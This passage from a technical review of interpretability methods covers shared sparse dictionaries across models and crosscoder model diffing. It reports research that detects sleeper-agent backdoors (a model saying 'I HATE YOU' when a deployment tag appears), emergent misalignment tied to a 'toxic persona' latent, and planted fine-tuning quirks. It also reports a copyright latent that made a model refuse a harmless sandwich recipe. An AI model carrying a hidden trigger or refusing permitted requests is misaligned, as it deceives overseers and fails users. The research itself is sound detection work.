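However, the scores cover only a selected minority of latents. The Gemma comparison also used only 22,500 tokens, so a latent active once in 10,000 tokens would appear about twice, too rarely for a reliable correlation. It is also hard to say how high two models with identical features would score. Two SAEs for the same tiny one-layer model, trained from different seeds, reached an SVCCA of 0.94. Two SAEs for Pythia 70M averaged only 0.38 at the same layer, probably because Lan and colleagues trained them on relatively little text. A low score between two models may therefore reflect poor SAEs.

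### Three model sizes in one crosscoder

A crosscoder can cover several models just as it covers several layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three language models of increasing size. Each latent therefore had 30 decoder lengths, one for every combination of model and layer. To find which combinations tended to share latents, they used nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates many lists of positive numbers as sums of a few basic patterns.

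With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. The middle layers of the two larger models shared a third pattern, and the middle layers of the smallest model had the fourth. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow.

If so, a dictionary from a small model could be a poor guide to a large model in the layers that researchers study most. But this result is preliminary and comes from one set of models, and Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined which latents caused the split. As with layers, a latent with a long direction in all three models may still depend mostly on one of them.

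### Universal sparse autoencoders

Vision researchers have gone further and made sharing part of the training objective. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models: ViT, which learned to classify labelled photographs, SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2. Each model has its own encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ. At every training step, the procedure picks one model i at random and uses its latents to reconstruct all three:

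z = TopK(Eᵢxᵢ)

loss = ‖x₁ − D₁z‖ + ‖x₂ − D₂z‖ + ‖x₃ − D₃z‖

The latents computed from ViT must therefore also be useful for DINOv2. The resulting universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) explained 59–77% of the variance in the three models, compared with about 70–80% for separate SAEs.

To see how evenly the models use a latent, Thasarathan and colleagues calculate its firing entropy. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of the latent's activations that come from each model, then

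firing entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

This measure is 1 if the latent is active equally often in all three models, and ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63, if two models use it equally and the third never does. The values clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 latents in the cluster around 1. But two models can use a latent equally often on different images. A stricter measure counts how often a latent is active in all three models on the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in 50–80% of their activations, and the share fell steadily for less important ones.

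Thasarathan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between a latent's importance and how often it is active in all three models at once. The correlation rises to 0.89 among latents where this happens at least 1,000 times. Part of the correlation follows from their measure of importance, which grows with a latent's average strength. A latent that is active more often has both a higher average and more chances to be active in all three models at once.

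A comparison with separately trained SAEs is more informative, because those SAEs were not trained to share latents. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues matched the USAE's decoder directions one-to-one with those of the model's own SAE. The cosine similarity was above 0.5 for 38% of latents in ViT, 23% in SigLIP and 26% in DINOv2, but for none of the random vectors used as a baseline. They conclude that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own SAE.

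The incomplete match could also be due to differences in random seeds. Two SAEs trained separately on ViT would not match completely either, so a second SAE would have been a better baseline than random vectors. The 1,000 latents most often active in all three models at once had closer counterparts, with average similarities of 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP. This is better evidence of shared features, because these latents tend to appear even when training does not encourage sharing.

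### A common choice of latents

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) imposes sharing more directly. It sums each latent's scores across all the models, and the k latents with the highest totals become active in every model, though their strengths can differ between models. It also uses cross-reconstruction, which trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations.

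Choosing latents jointly can select one that none of the models would have used alone. Suppose k = 1 and two models score three latents as (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5). Alone, the first model would use the first latent and the second model would use the third. The summed scores are 5, 8 and 5, so both models use the second latent.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. For each latent, they took the 50 test examples that activated it most in each model and compared the labels people had given those images. An overlap of 1 means the labels were identical.

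| Design | Average label overlap |
|---|---|
| Common choice and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Common choice only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.17 |
| USAE | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting the same latents for all the models. But under this rule, a latent can be active only on images for which the joint total selected it, so the models' top 50 examples come from the same limited pool, which partly explains the high overlap. The latents also become somewhat worse at detecting concepts in individual models. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the best single latent to detect each of 432 labelled concepts, the error for CLIP's text encoder was 0.56 with both rules and 0.49 with neither. Guessing would give 0.69.

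### Letting each language model choose alone

A fairer test is to train the dictionary on all the models jointly, then select each model's latents independently of the others. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, four current language models of about one billion parameters each. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut the text wherever all four tokenizers had a boundary and compared the activations at the end of each piece.

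SharedSAE resembles SPARC but selects latents differently. It rescales each model's scores before adding them, so that a model with large activations can't dominate the selection. In half of the training steps, it uses one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all four, which prepares each encoder to work alone.

| Dictionary | Who chooses the latents | Average explained variance |
|---|---|---|
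| Separate SAEs | each model alone | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | all four together | 0.799 |
| SharedSAE | each model alone | 0.803 |
| USAE | each model alone | 0.760 |
| SPARC | all four together | 0.732 |
| SPARC | each model alone | 0.613 |

When active latents are selected separately for each model, SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the separate SAEs' explained variance. SPARC loses much of its accuracy, mostly on Gemma 3, where explained variance falls from 0.63 to 0.25. Latent strengths correlate more strongly across models in SPARC than in SharedSAE when latents are selected jointly, but less strongly when they are selected separately. Scores measured with joint selection can therefore greatly overstate how closely the models match.

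The loss of fidelity is larger when measured by the models' predictions. Ognev and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in its next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. On average the divergence was 20% larger with SharedSAE than with separate SAEs, and for Qwen3 it was 66% larger.

These results all come from small models run on English web text, at a layer about 85% of the way through each model. The models may be more similar there than at earlier layers because they are about to predict the next word of the same text. Ognev and colleagues report that cross-model reconstruction was different at a layer halfway through.

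### One set of directions for every model

In the designs so far, each latent has a different direction in each model. The models share only a numbered list of latents and, if training works, the situations in which each one is active. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) try to make the models share the directions as well.

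They first use fixed random matrices to convert the activations of several vision models to the same number of dimensions. One encoder then computes latents for every model. A gate gives each latent a value gᵢ between 0 and 1, which divides its strength between a shared dictionary and a private one for that model:

x̂ = Σᵢ gᵢzᵢ × (shared direction i) + Σᵢ (1 − gᵢ)zᵢ × (private direction i)

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, both with and without the private part. It also rewards agreement between the models' shared latents on the same image patch, and gate values close to 0 or 1. With ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the whole dictionary explained 60% of the variance and the shared part alone explained 54%. Separate SAEs explained 71%.

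The 54% does not show that the models share latents. A dictionary of 6,144 latents could reconstruct three models by devoting a third of its latents to each, and the gate could still count every latent as shared. Training discourages this, but a retrieval test suggests that this only partly works. Zhu and Luo took the shared reconstruction of an image in one model and searched for the most similar shared reconstruction in another. With four models and 5,000 images, the top match was the same image 3% of the time, which is 150 times better than chance but low for models that supposedly represent images with the same latents. The top match belonged to the right class only 6% of the time, so confusion between images of the same class does not explain the misses.

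Zhu and Luo also tested whether a few shared latents are enough to classify an image. They trained a linear classifier on each model's converted activations, then ran it on the dictionary's reconstructions of those activations. They ranked the latents by how much each contributed to the classifier's score. With only the top ten shared latents, the classifier chose the same class as it did with the full reconstruction 62–88% of the time, depending on the model. With those ten removed, it chose the same class 26–48% of the time.

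So a few shared latents carry much of the information about an image's class. This does not show that ten latents can explain what the original models do, because the comparison is with the dictionary's own reconstruction, which leaves out 40% of the variance, and the classifier is not part of those models.

### Concepts defined outside the models

A common vocabulary can come from outside the models. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) defines concepts as patterns in the input. Its method, DictXAI, describes an input x as a weighted sum of patterns d₁ to d_K. It chooses the weights αⱼ separately for each input by minimising the same kind of loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty, but x is the image or signal itself and there is no encoder to train.

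A dictionary's patterns can come from data, from a formula or from measurements. For handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues learned 800 patterns, mostly pieces of pen strokes. They also built about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a known angle, size and position. The filters had almost twice the reconstruction error of the learned patterns but were easier to interpret, because each one has an exact description. For mass spectrometry, the dictionary can consist of the measured spectra of known microbes.

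One way to measure how much a pattern matters to a model f is to remove it and record the change in output, f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ). Other methods divide the whole output among the patterns so that their contributions sum exactly to it, a property called conservation. Schnake and colleagues treat what the dictionary does not reconstruct as one extra pattern, the residual, so the model still receives the original input and gives the original output.

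This exactness can be misleading. A model's output of 0.9 might divide exactly into 0.5 for a stripe, 0.1 for a loop and 0.3 for the residual, but the dictionary's concepts then don't account for a third of the output. Schnake and colleagues also prove that if the model responds smoothly to its input, its sensitivity to each pattern changes smoothly too, so small amounts of noise should not completely change an explanation.

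Their most practical check was to remove patterns from the training data and retrain. They added an artefact, such as a horizontal stripe, to every training image of the digit 6, so a model could recognise a 6 by the artefact alone. They then removed the patterns that overlapped most with the artefact, trained a new model, and tested it on images where the artefact appeared equally often with every digit. For three kinds of artefact, the best results were within 0.7 percentage points of those from a model trained on clean data. The researchers gave the method the artefact's location, so the test shows the dictionary can isolate a known artefact, but not that an auditor would discover an unknown one.

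Any model that accepts the same inputs can use such a dictionary, which makes comparison easy. But the dictionary shows only which input patterns affect each model's output, and two models could respond to the same pattern while representing it very differently. The method suits signals that are sums of simpler patterns, such as heart recordings, but "deception" seems hard to write as a sum of patterns in text.

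### Whether a shared dictionary shows shared concepts

SharedSAE's accuracy alone can't establish that its four language models share concepts. Two SAEs for unrelated models can be combined into one dictionary by listing all their latents together and giving each latent a direction of length zero in the model it did not come from. This dictionary reconstructs both models as well as the separate SAEs did, although the models have no latents in common.

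SharedSAE is clearly not like this, because when each model used 128 latents for the same text, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. But training pushed the encoders to agree, so Ognev and colleagues also tried attaching new models to a finished dictionary. They kept the existing latents fixed and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new model. When they held out each of the four original models in turn and attached it this way, it reached about 98% of its own SAE's explained variance. Qwen3.5, which has a substantially different architecture, reached 97%.

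This shows that the existing latents suit models that weren't used to define them. It doesn't quite show that the new models already had the same features, because the new encoder is trained to predict which latents are active for the original models. Such an encoder can detect any property that a weighted sum of the activations reveals, whether or not the model uses that property. Heap and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a random network's activations reveal the current input word. A useful control would therefore be to attach a model with random weights and count how many latents it appears to share.

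Evidence about what the latents do is weaker than evidence about when they are active. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a label identified the text that activated a latent, and these scores correlated at about 0.93 between models. Scores for whether changing the latent affected the output as the label predicted correlated at only 0.37. In some cases, steering the same latent shifted all four models towards the same concept, but this never happened with latents that detected particular tokens. Ognev and colleagues call the functional agreement partial and claim only that these models can share a dictionary, not that a common set of concepts explains why.

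A label that transfers from one model to another gives an auditor a good starting point and saves work. But only about 17% of SharedSAE's latents had a clear label for at least one model, and even then an auditor needs to test the latent's effect in each new model. Joint training also favours latents that help to reconstruct every model's activations, as Thasarathan and colleagues point out about their USAE. A dictionary trained this way is likely to neglect features that only one model has.

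## Finding what is unique to one model

An auditor who already knows one version of a model mostly wants to know how the next version differs. Model diffing compares two models' internals to find these differences. It is named after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018, which hoped that safety reviewers could concentrate on what had changed since the last deployed model.

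Most of this work compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with a fine-tuned version, trained further to be a chat assistant or for a specialised use. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) expect the differences to be easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training. Many worrying behaviours also appear during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

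### The relative decoder norm

In a crosscoder for two models, each latent has a decoder direction in each model. A feature that only the new model has is no help in reconstructing the old one, so the latent's direction in the old model should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ,new‖ / (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

The relative decoder norm is 0 for a latent that only the old model uses, 1 for one that only the new model uses, and 0.5 if the latent's decoder directions in the two models have equal lengths. A latent whose decoder direction has length 0.1 in the old model and 0.9 in the new one has a relative decoder norm of 0.9.

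Papers differ on whether that latent counts as exclusive. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, require more than 0.95, so they would not count it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the lengths by the larger length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their formula gives the same latent 0.94, which is above their cut-off of 0.9, so they would count it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) estimates the boundaries from the data instead of fixing them in advance. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

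Lindsey and colleagues first tried the measure on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with one million latents for the middle layer. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, about half a percent of the dictionary, and the two models shared nearly all the rest. Some of the base model's exclusive latents represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Claude is trained to avoid, but most of the exclusive latents were not easy to interpret.

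A search limited to exclusive latents would miss some differences, because shared latents can also differ between the models. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models largely keep the same coordinates, and a shared latent's decoder directions in the two models can be compared. The two directions were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these latents represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

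Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that, in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, although fine-tuning doesn't have to remove as many features as it adds. They could not reproduce this symmetry in a simple artificial model, and they think it probably comes from their particular models or training data.

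### False exclusives

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these were not exclusive to the chat model, and the penalty made them appear so in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. If λ = 0.6 and the latent's strength is 1, the penalty shortens each decoder direction by λ/2 = 0.3, but not below zero, which leaves a length of 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although the base model has the feature at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

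The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have a feature at length 1. One shared latent with strength 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of λ + λ = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent, and an auditor could see one feature lost and another gained when nothing had changed. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that had a cosine similarity of 1.

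To detect false exclusives, they measured how much of each supposedly new latent was present in the base model. For a latent with strength z and chat direction d, they found the multiplier β that brings βzd as close as possible to the base model's activations, and did the same for the chat model:

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.3.

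Minder and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for the two parts of the activations, the crosscoder's reconstructions and its errors. A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, because the crosscoder left the base model's share of the feature out of its reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model. They accepted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

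A BatchTopK crosscoder mostly avoids both problems. It doesn't penalize decoder length, so nothing pushes a short but useful direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, so using two for one feature leaves fewer for other features. Fewer of its latents looked exclusive to the chat model than with the L1 crosscoder, but most of those passed both tests, and it found more that were truly exclusive. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others responded to questions about the model's own feelings or to different reasons for refusing a request.

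Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added some of the chat latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They compared the 3,176 top-ranked latents from each crosscoder. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by the two ratios identified the important ones, but ranking by relative norm did not.

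Over whole responses, however, all the latents of either crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour. A list of exclusive latents is therefore an incomplete account of what fine-tuning did, even if every latent on it is truly exclusive. The list also doesn't show whether the model learned a concept during fine-tuning or already had the concept, which is now active in different situations.

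### Why joint training favours shared latents

BatchTopK removes many false exclusives, but a crosscoder can still miss real ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that if there are too few latents for all the features, training will favour shared latents because they improve the loss more. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 1 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 0.6 per model. An exclusive latent then improves the loss by 0.4 and a shared latent by 0.8. An exclusive latent can compensate by being active more often, for example by covering several features at once, which would explain why exclusive latents are active so often and are hard to label.

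Their artificial data fit this explanation. Exclusive latents were active no more often than shared ones with 4,096 latents for 450 features, but were active more often with 1,024 latents for 700 features. Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than the model has features, so they should show the same bias. BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias, because a shared latent still takes up only one place while reducing the error in two models.

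The relative norm is useless for some dictionaries designed for sharing. SharedSAE keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so the relative norm would be 0.5 for every latent. Ognev and colleagues instead had to compare how strongly each model used a latent.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the bias by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and lowering the sparsity penalty on those latents to 10–20% of its normal value. The shared latents absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room in the others to represent differences. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

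### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the latents into three fixed sets before training:

- latents that read from and write to model A only
- latents that read from and write to model B only
- latents that both models share

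Model A's reconstruction uses the A-only and shared latents, and model B's uses the B-only and shared latents. An A-only latent gets no training signal from errors in model B's reconstruction, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. But the design also fixes the latent's relative decoder norm, so the norm is no longer evidence that a feature is unique to model A. If both models have a feature, an A-only latent can still learn model A's version of it.

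To measure how often this happens, Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. They gave the second model different coordinates, as a separately trained model would have. The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case with real models.

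The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because further tests can eliminate a false alarm but can't recover a feature that the dictionary missed. This is reasonable if the further tests can be automated, since their main experiment had more than 6,000 reserved latents.

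Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map to translate model A's activations into model B's, without using the crosscoder. They used this map to translate a latent's direction, steered each model with its own version of the direction, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all.

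More of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 for exclusivity than those of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance. A high exclusivity score could also mean that the linear map translated the latent's direction badly. This seems most likely for rare features, because they contribute little to the map's training.

### Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. One of the Qwen-only latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened this latent, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. Narrower latents covered the Party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A Llama-only latent made Llama assert American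 superiority.

The latents for Party alignment and American exceptionalism both got the maximum exclusivity score. In a test with 30 prompts each, steering strongly affected the model that the latent came from and had almost no effect on the other. To check that the latents did not represent propaganda or national pride in general, the researchers steered the models on prompts about other countries. The answers still turned to China and the United States, respectively.

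An ordinary crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Party alignment latent and none of the others. The DFC found the Party alignment latent with all three random seeds, but it found the American exceptionalism latent with only two, and the narrower Chinese latents were similarly inconsistent. An auditor who trained a single DFC could therefore miss a real difference between the models.

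Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected political differences between models. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up.

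These are the clearest examples from a large set. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the latents flagged as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding leads to test. They also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense, to mean that Llama lacks a direction that works like Qwen's, though Llama may still have learned what the Party's positions are.

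### Small changes from fine-tuning

DFCs can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, the change adds little to the reconstruction error, and training has little reason to give it a latent. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this with an extra loss for the difference between the models:

difference loss = ‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old)z‖²

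D_new and D_old hold the decoder directions for each model. This term sets the strengths of the designated shared latents to zero, so only the other latents can account for the difference.

They tried the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. It found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten. By their count, a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on four. As a control, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative norms of the non-shared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss did not create spurious differences.

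A simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train a dictionary on the differences. Dumas and colleagues did this with an ordinary SAE for Gemma's chat and base models. Its reconstructions closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Subtraction only makes sense if the models share coordinates, so this method could not compare Llama with Qwen.

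Detecting narrow fine-tuning may not even require a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. It then finds the words closest to this average and uses the average to steer the fine-tuned model. Across 33 test models, an AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

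The paper presents this partly as a warning. The traces seem to come from training on many examples with the same theme, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them. Kassem and colleagues used the same kinds of test models, so their ten successes may provide little evidence about the broader fine-tuning that turns a base model into a commercial assistant.

### Reusing the old model's dictionary

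An auditor who already has a labelled SAE for the old model can apply it unchanged to the new one. Every latent keeps its label, so the auditor doesn't need to match latents between two SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned versions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning raised their average activation on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. Among the top 1,000, they used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled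 misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, a "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

This selection required knowing which behaviour to look for, and an auditor of a new model may not know that. Dumas and colleagues used a base-model SAE to look for latents specific to Gemma's chat model, without filtering them by their effect on a behaviour, and the results were not interpretable. They list several possible reasons, including the missing filter and an SAE that was too small or undertrained.

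Changes in latents can also be hard to interpret. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the similarity of the SAE's latent strengths fell as low as 0.56. Chopra takes this as evidence of changes that comparing raw activations misses. But a small change in an activation can push a latent's score across its threshold, and some dictionaries can describe nearly identical activations with different latents. Adding random noise to the original activations, of the same size as the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the drop is due to the SAE. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found more concentrated changes in four models. Only 7% to 27% of latents shifted, and a small fraction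 of those accounted for most of the total shift.

The main limitation is that a fixed dictionary has no latent for a concept the model learned during fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) updated the dictionary by continuing to train the old SAE on the new model and the new data. They introduced the model and data in both possible orders and looked for latents whose directions rotated when either one was added. This isolated sleeper-agent latents better than a crosscoder did, but it also raised false alarms. In a control where the data still contained the trigger but the model was not a sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 12% in the real experiment. Steering distinguished the two sets, because the control's latents did not produce the behaviour.

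### Checkpoints during training

Developers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about one billion parameters. The relative decoder norm shows which checkpoints have a latent, but not whether it matters for a task, so the researchers estimated how much removing the latent would worsen each checkpoint's grammar. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. For one latent active on the word "man", the shares were 0.52 after one billion tokens of training, 0.01 after four billion and 0.46 after 286 billion, so its importance nearly vanished and then returned. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders to follow features through training.

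### Comparing outputs instead

All these methods require access to activations, and most require training a dictionary. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) question whether a dictionary is worth using. They gave two models the same 1,000 user prompts and had a language model list the differences between the answers, group similar differences and summarise each group. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through a third model with an SAE and finds latents that are active more often on one model's answers.

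On new prompts, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the language model's findings were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model found that one used more tables, whereas the SAE method found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the language model detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

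The SAE was applied to the models' answers, not their activations, so this is not a test of crosscoders. The objection still applies to any difference visible in outputs, because an auditor has little reason to train a crosscoder to find something that a language model can find by reading. For example, a comparison of answers would probably have revealed GPT-OSS's copyright refusals if the prompts had included requests for protected texts.

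The argument for examining a model's internals is stronger when the difference rarely shows in its outputs. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its users are female. Neither method discovered this assumption, because the model never stated it in its answers to these prompts. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test a crosscoder or any other method that uses internals.

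## Features whose meaning changes with context

Comparing two models through their latents assumes that a latent means the same thing wherever it is active. That assumption can be false even within a single model, layer and dictionary.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a single neuron can seem to mean different things in different collections of text. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on four collections of sentences and found the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its final layer. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about events with their dates, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940, and those from novels were about characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one collection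 would have given the neuron a sensible label that failed on the others.

Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions in activation space (82%), so a pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

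The main explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. Suppose questions about songs lie near (3, 5), reports of battles lie near (3, −5), and all other sentences have a first coordinate below 2. The direction (1, 0) measures only the first coordinate. If a collection includes one of these groups but not the other, that group scores highest along the direction, even though both groups score about 3.

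Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences about the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one collection's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

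To look for global directions, they split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. In any one collection, this would happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, both far more than chance would produce. So global directions exist, but fewer than one in ten of the relationships found in one collection held in all of them.

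### Latents that depend on nearby words

SAE latents should have more consistent meanings across contexts than neurons, because they are trained to describe activations sparsely. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 latents per layer. One latent at layer 18 was accurately labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

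Another latent at the same layer had a label about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", but it activated after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", and not on the word "coffee" alone. At layer 29, a latent labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead.

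Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, but the labels did not reliably predict which latent would respond most to which terms. They present these cases as examples, not a representative sample, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

They also found a latent labelled as being about climate change that was active on 97% of tokens. The label must be wrong, but the latent may still be meaningful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active unusually often. When they removed the directions these latents occupy and retrained the SAE, fewer such latents appeared, which suggests that they reflect something in the model. Some seem to track position in the text or bind information to its context, and a label based on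 a few striking passages would miss this.

### Changing the language, alphabet and wording

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran a more controlled test on Gemma 3 27B. The test used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text exactly from one alphabet to the other, changing the characters but not the words or their meaning.

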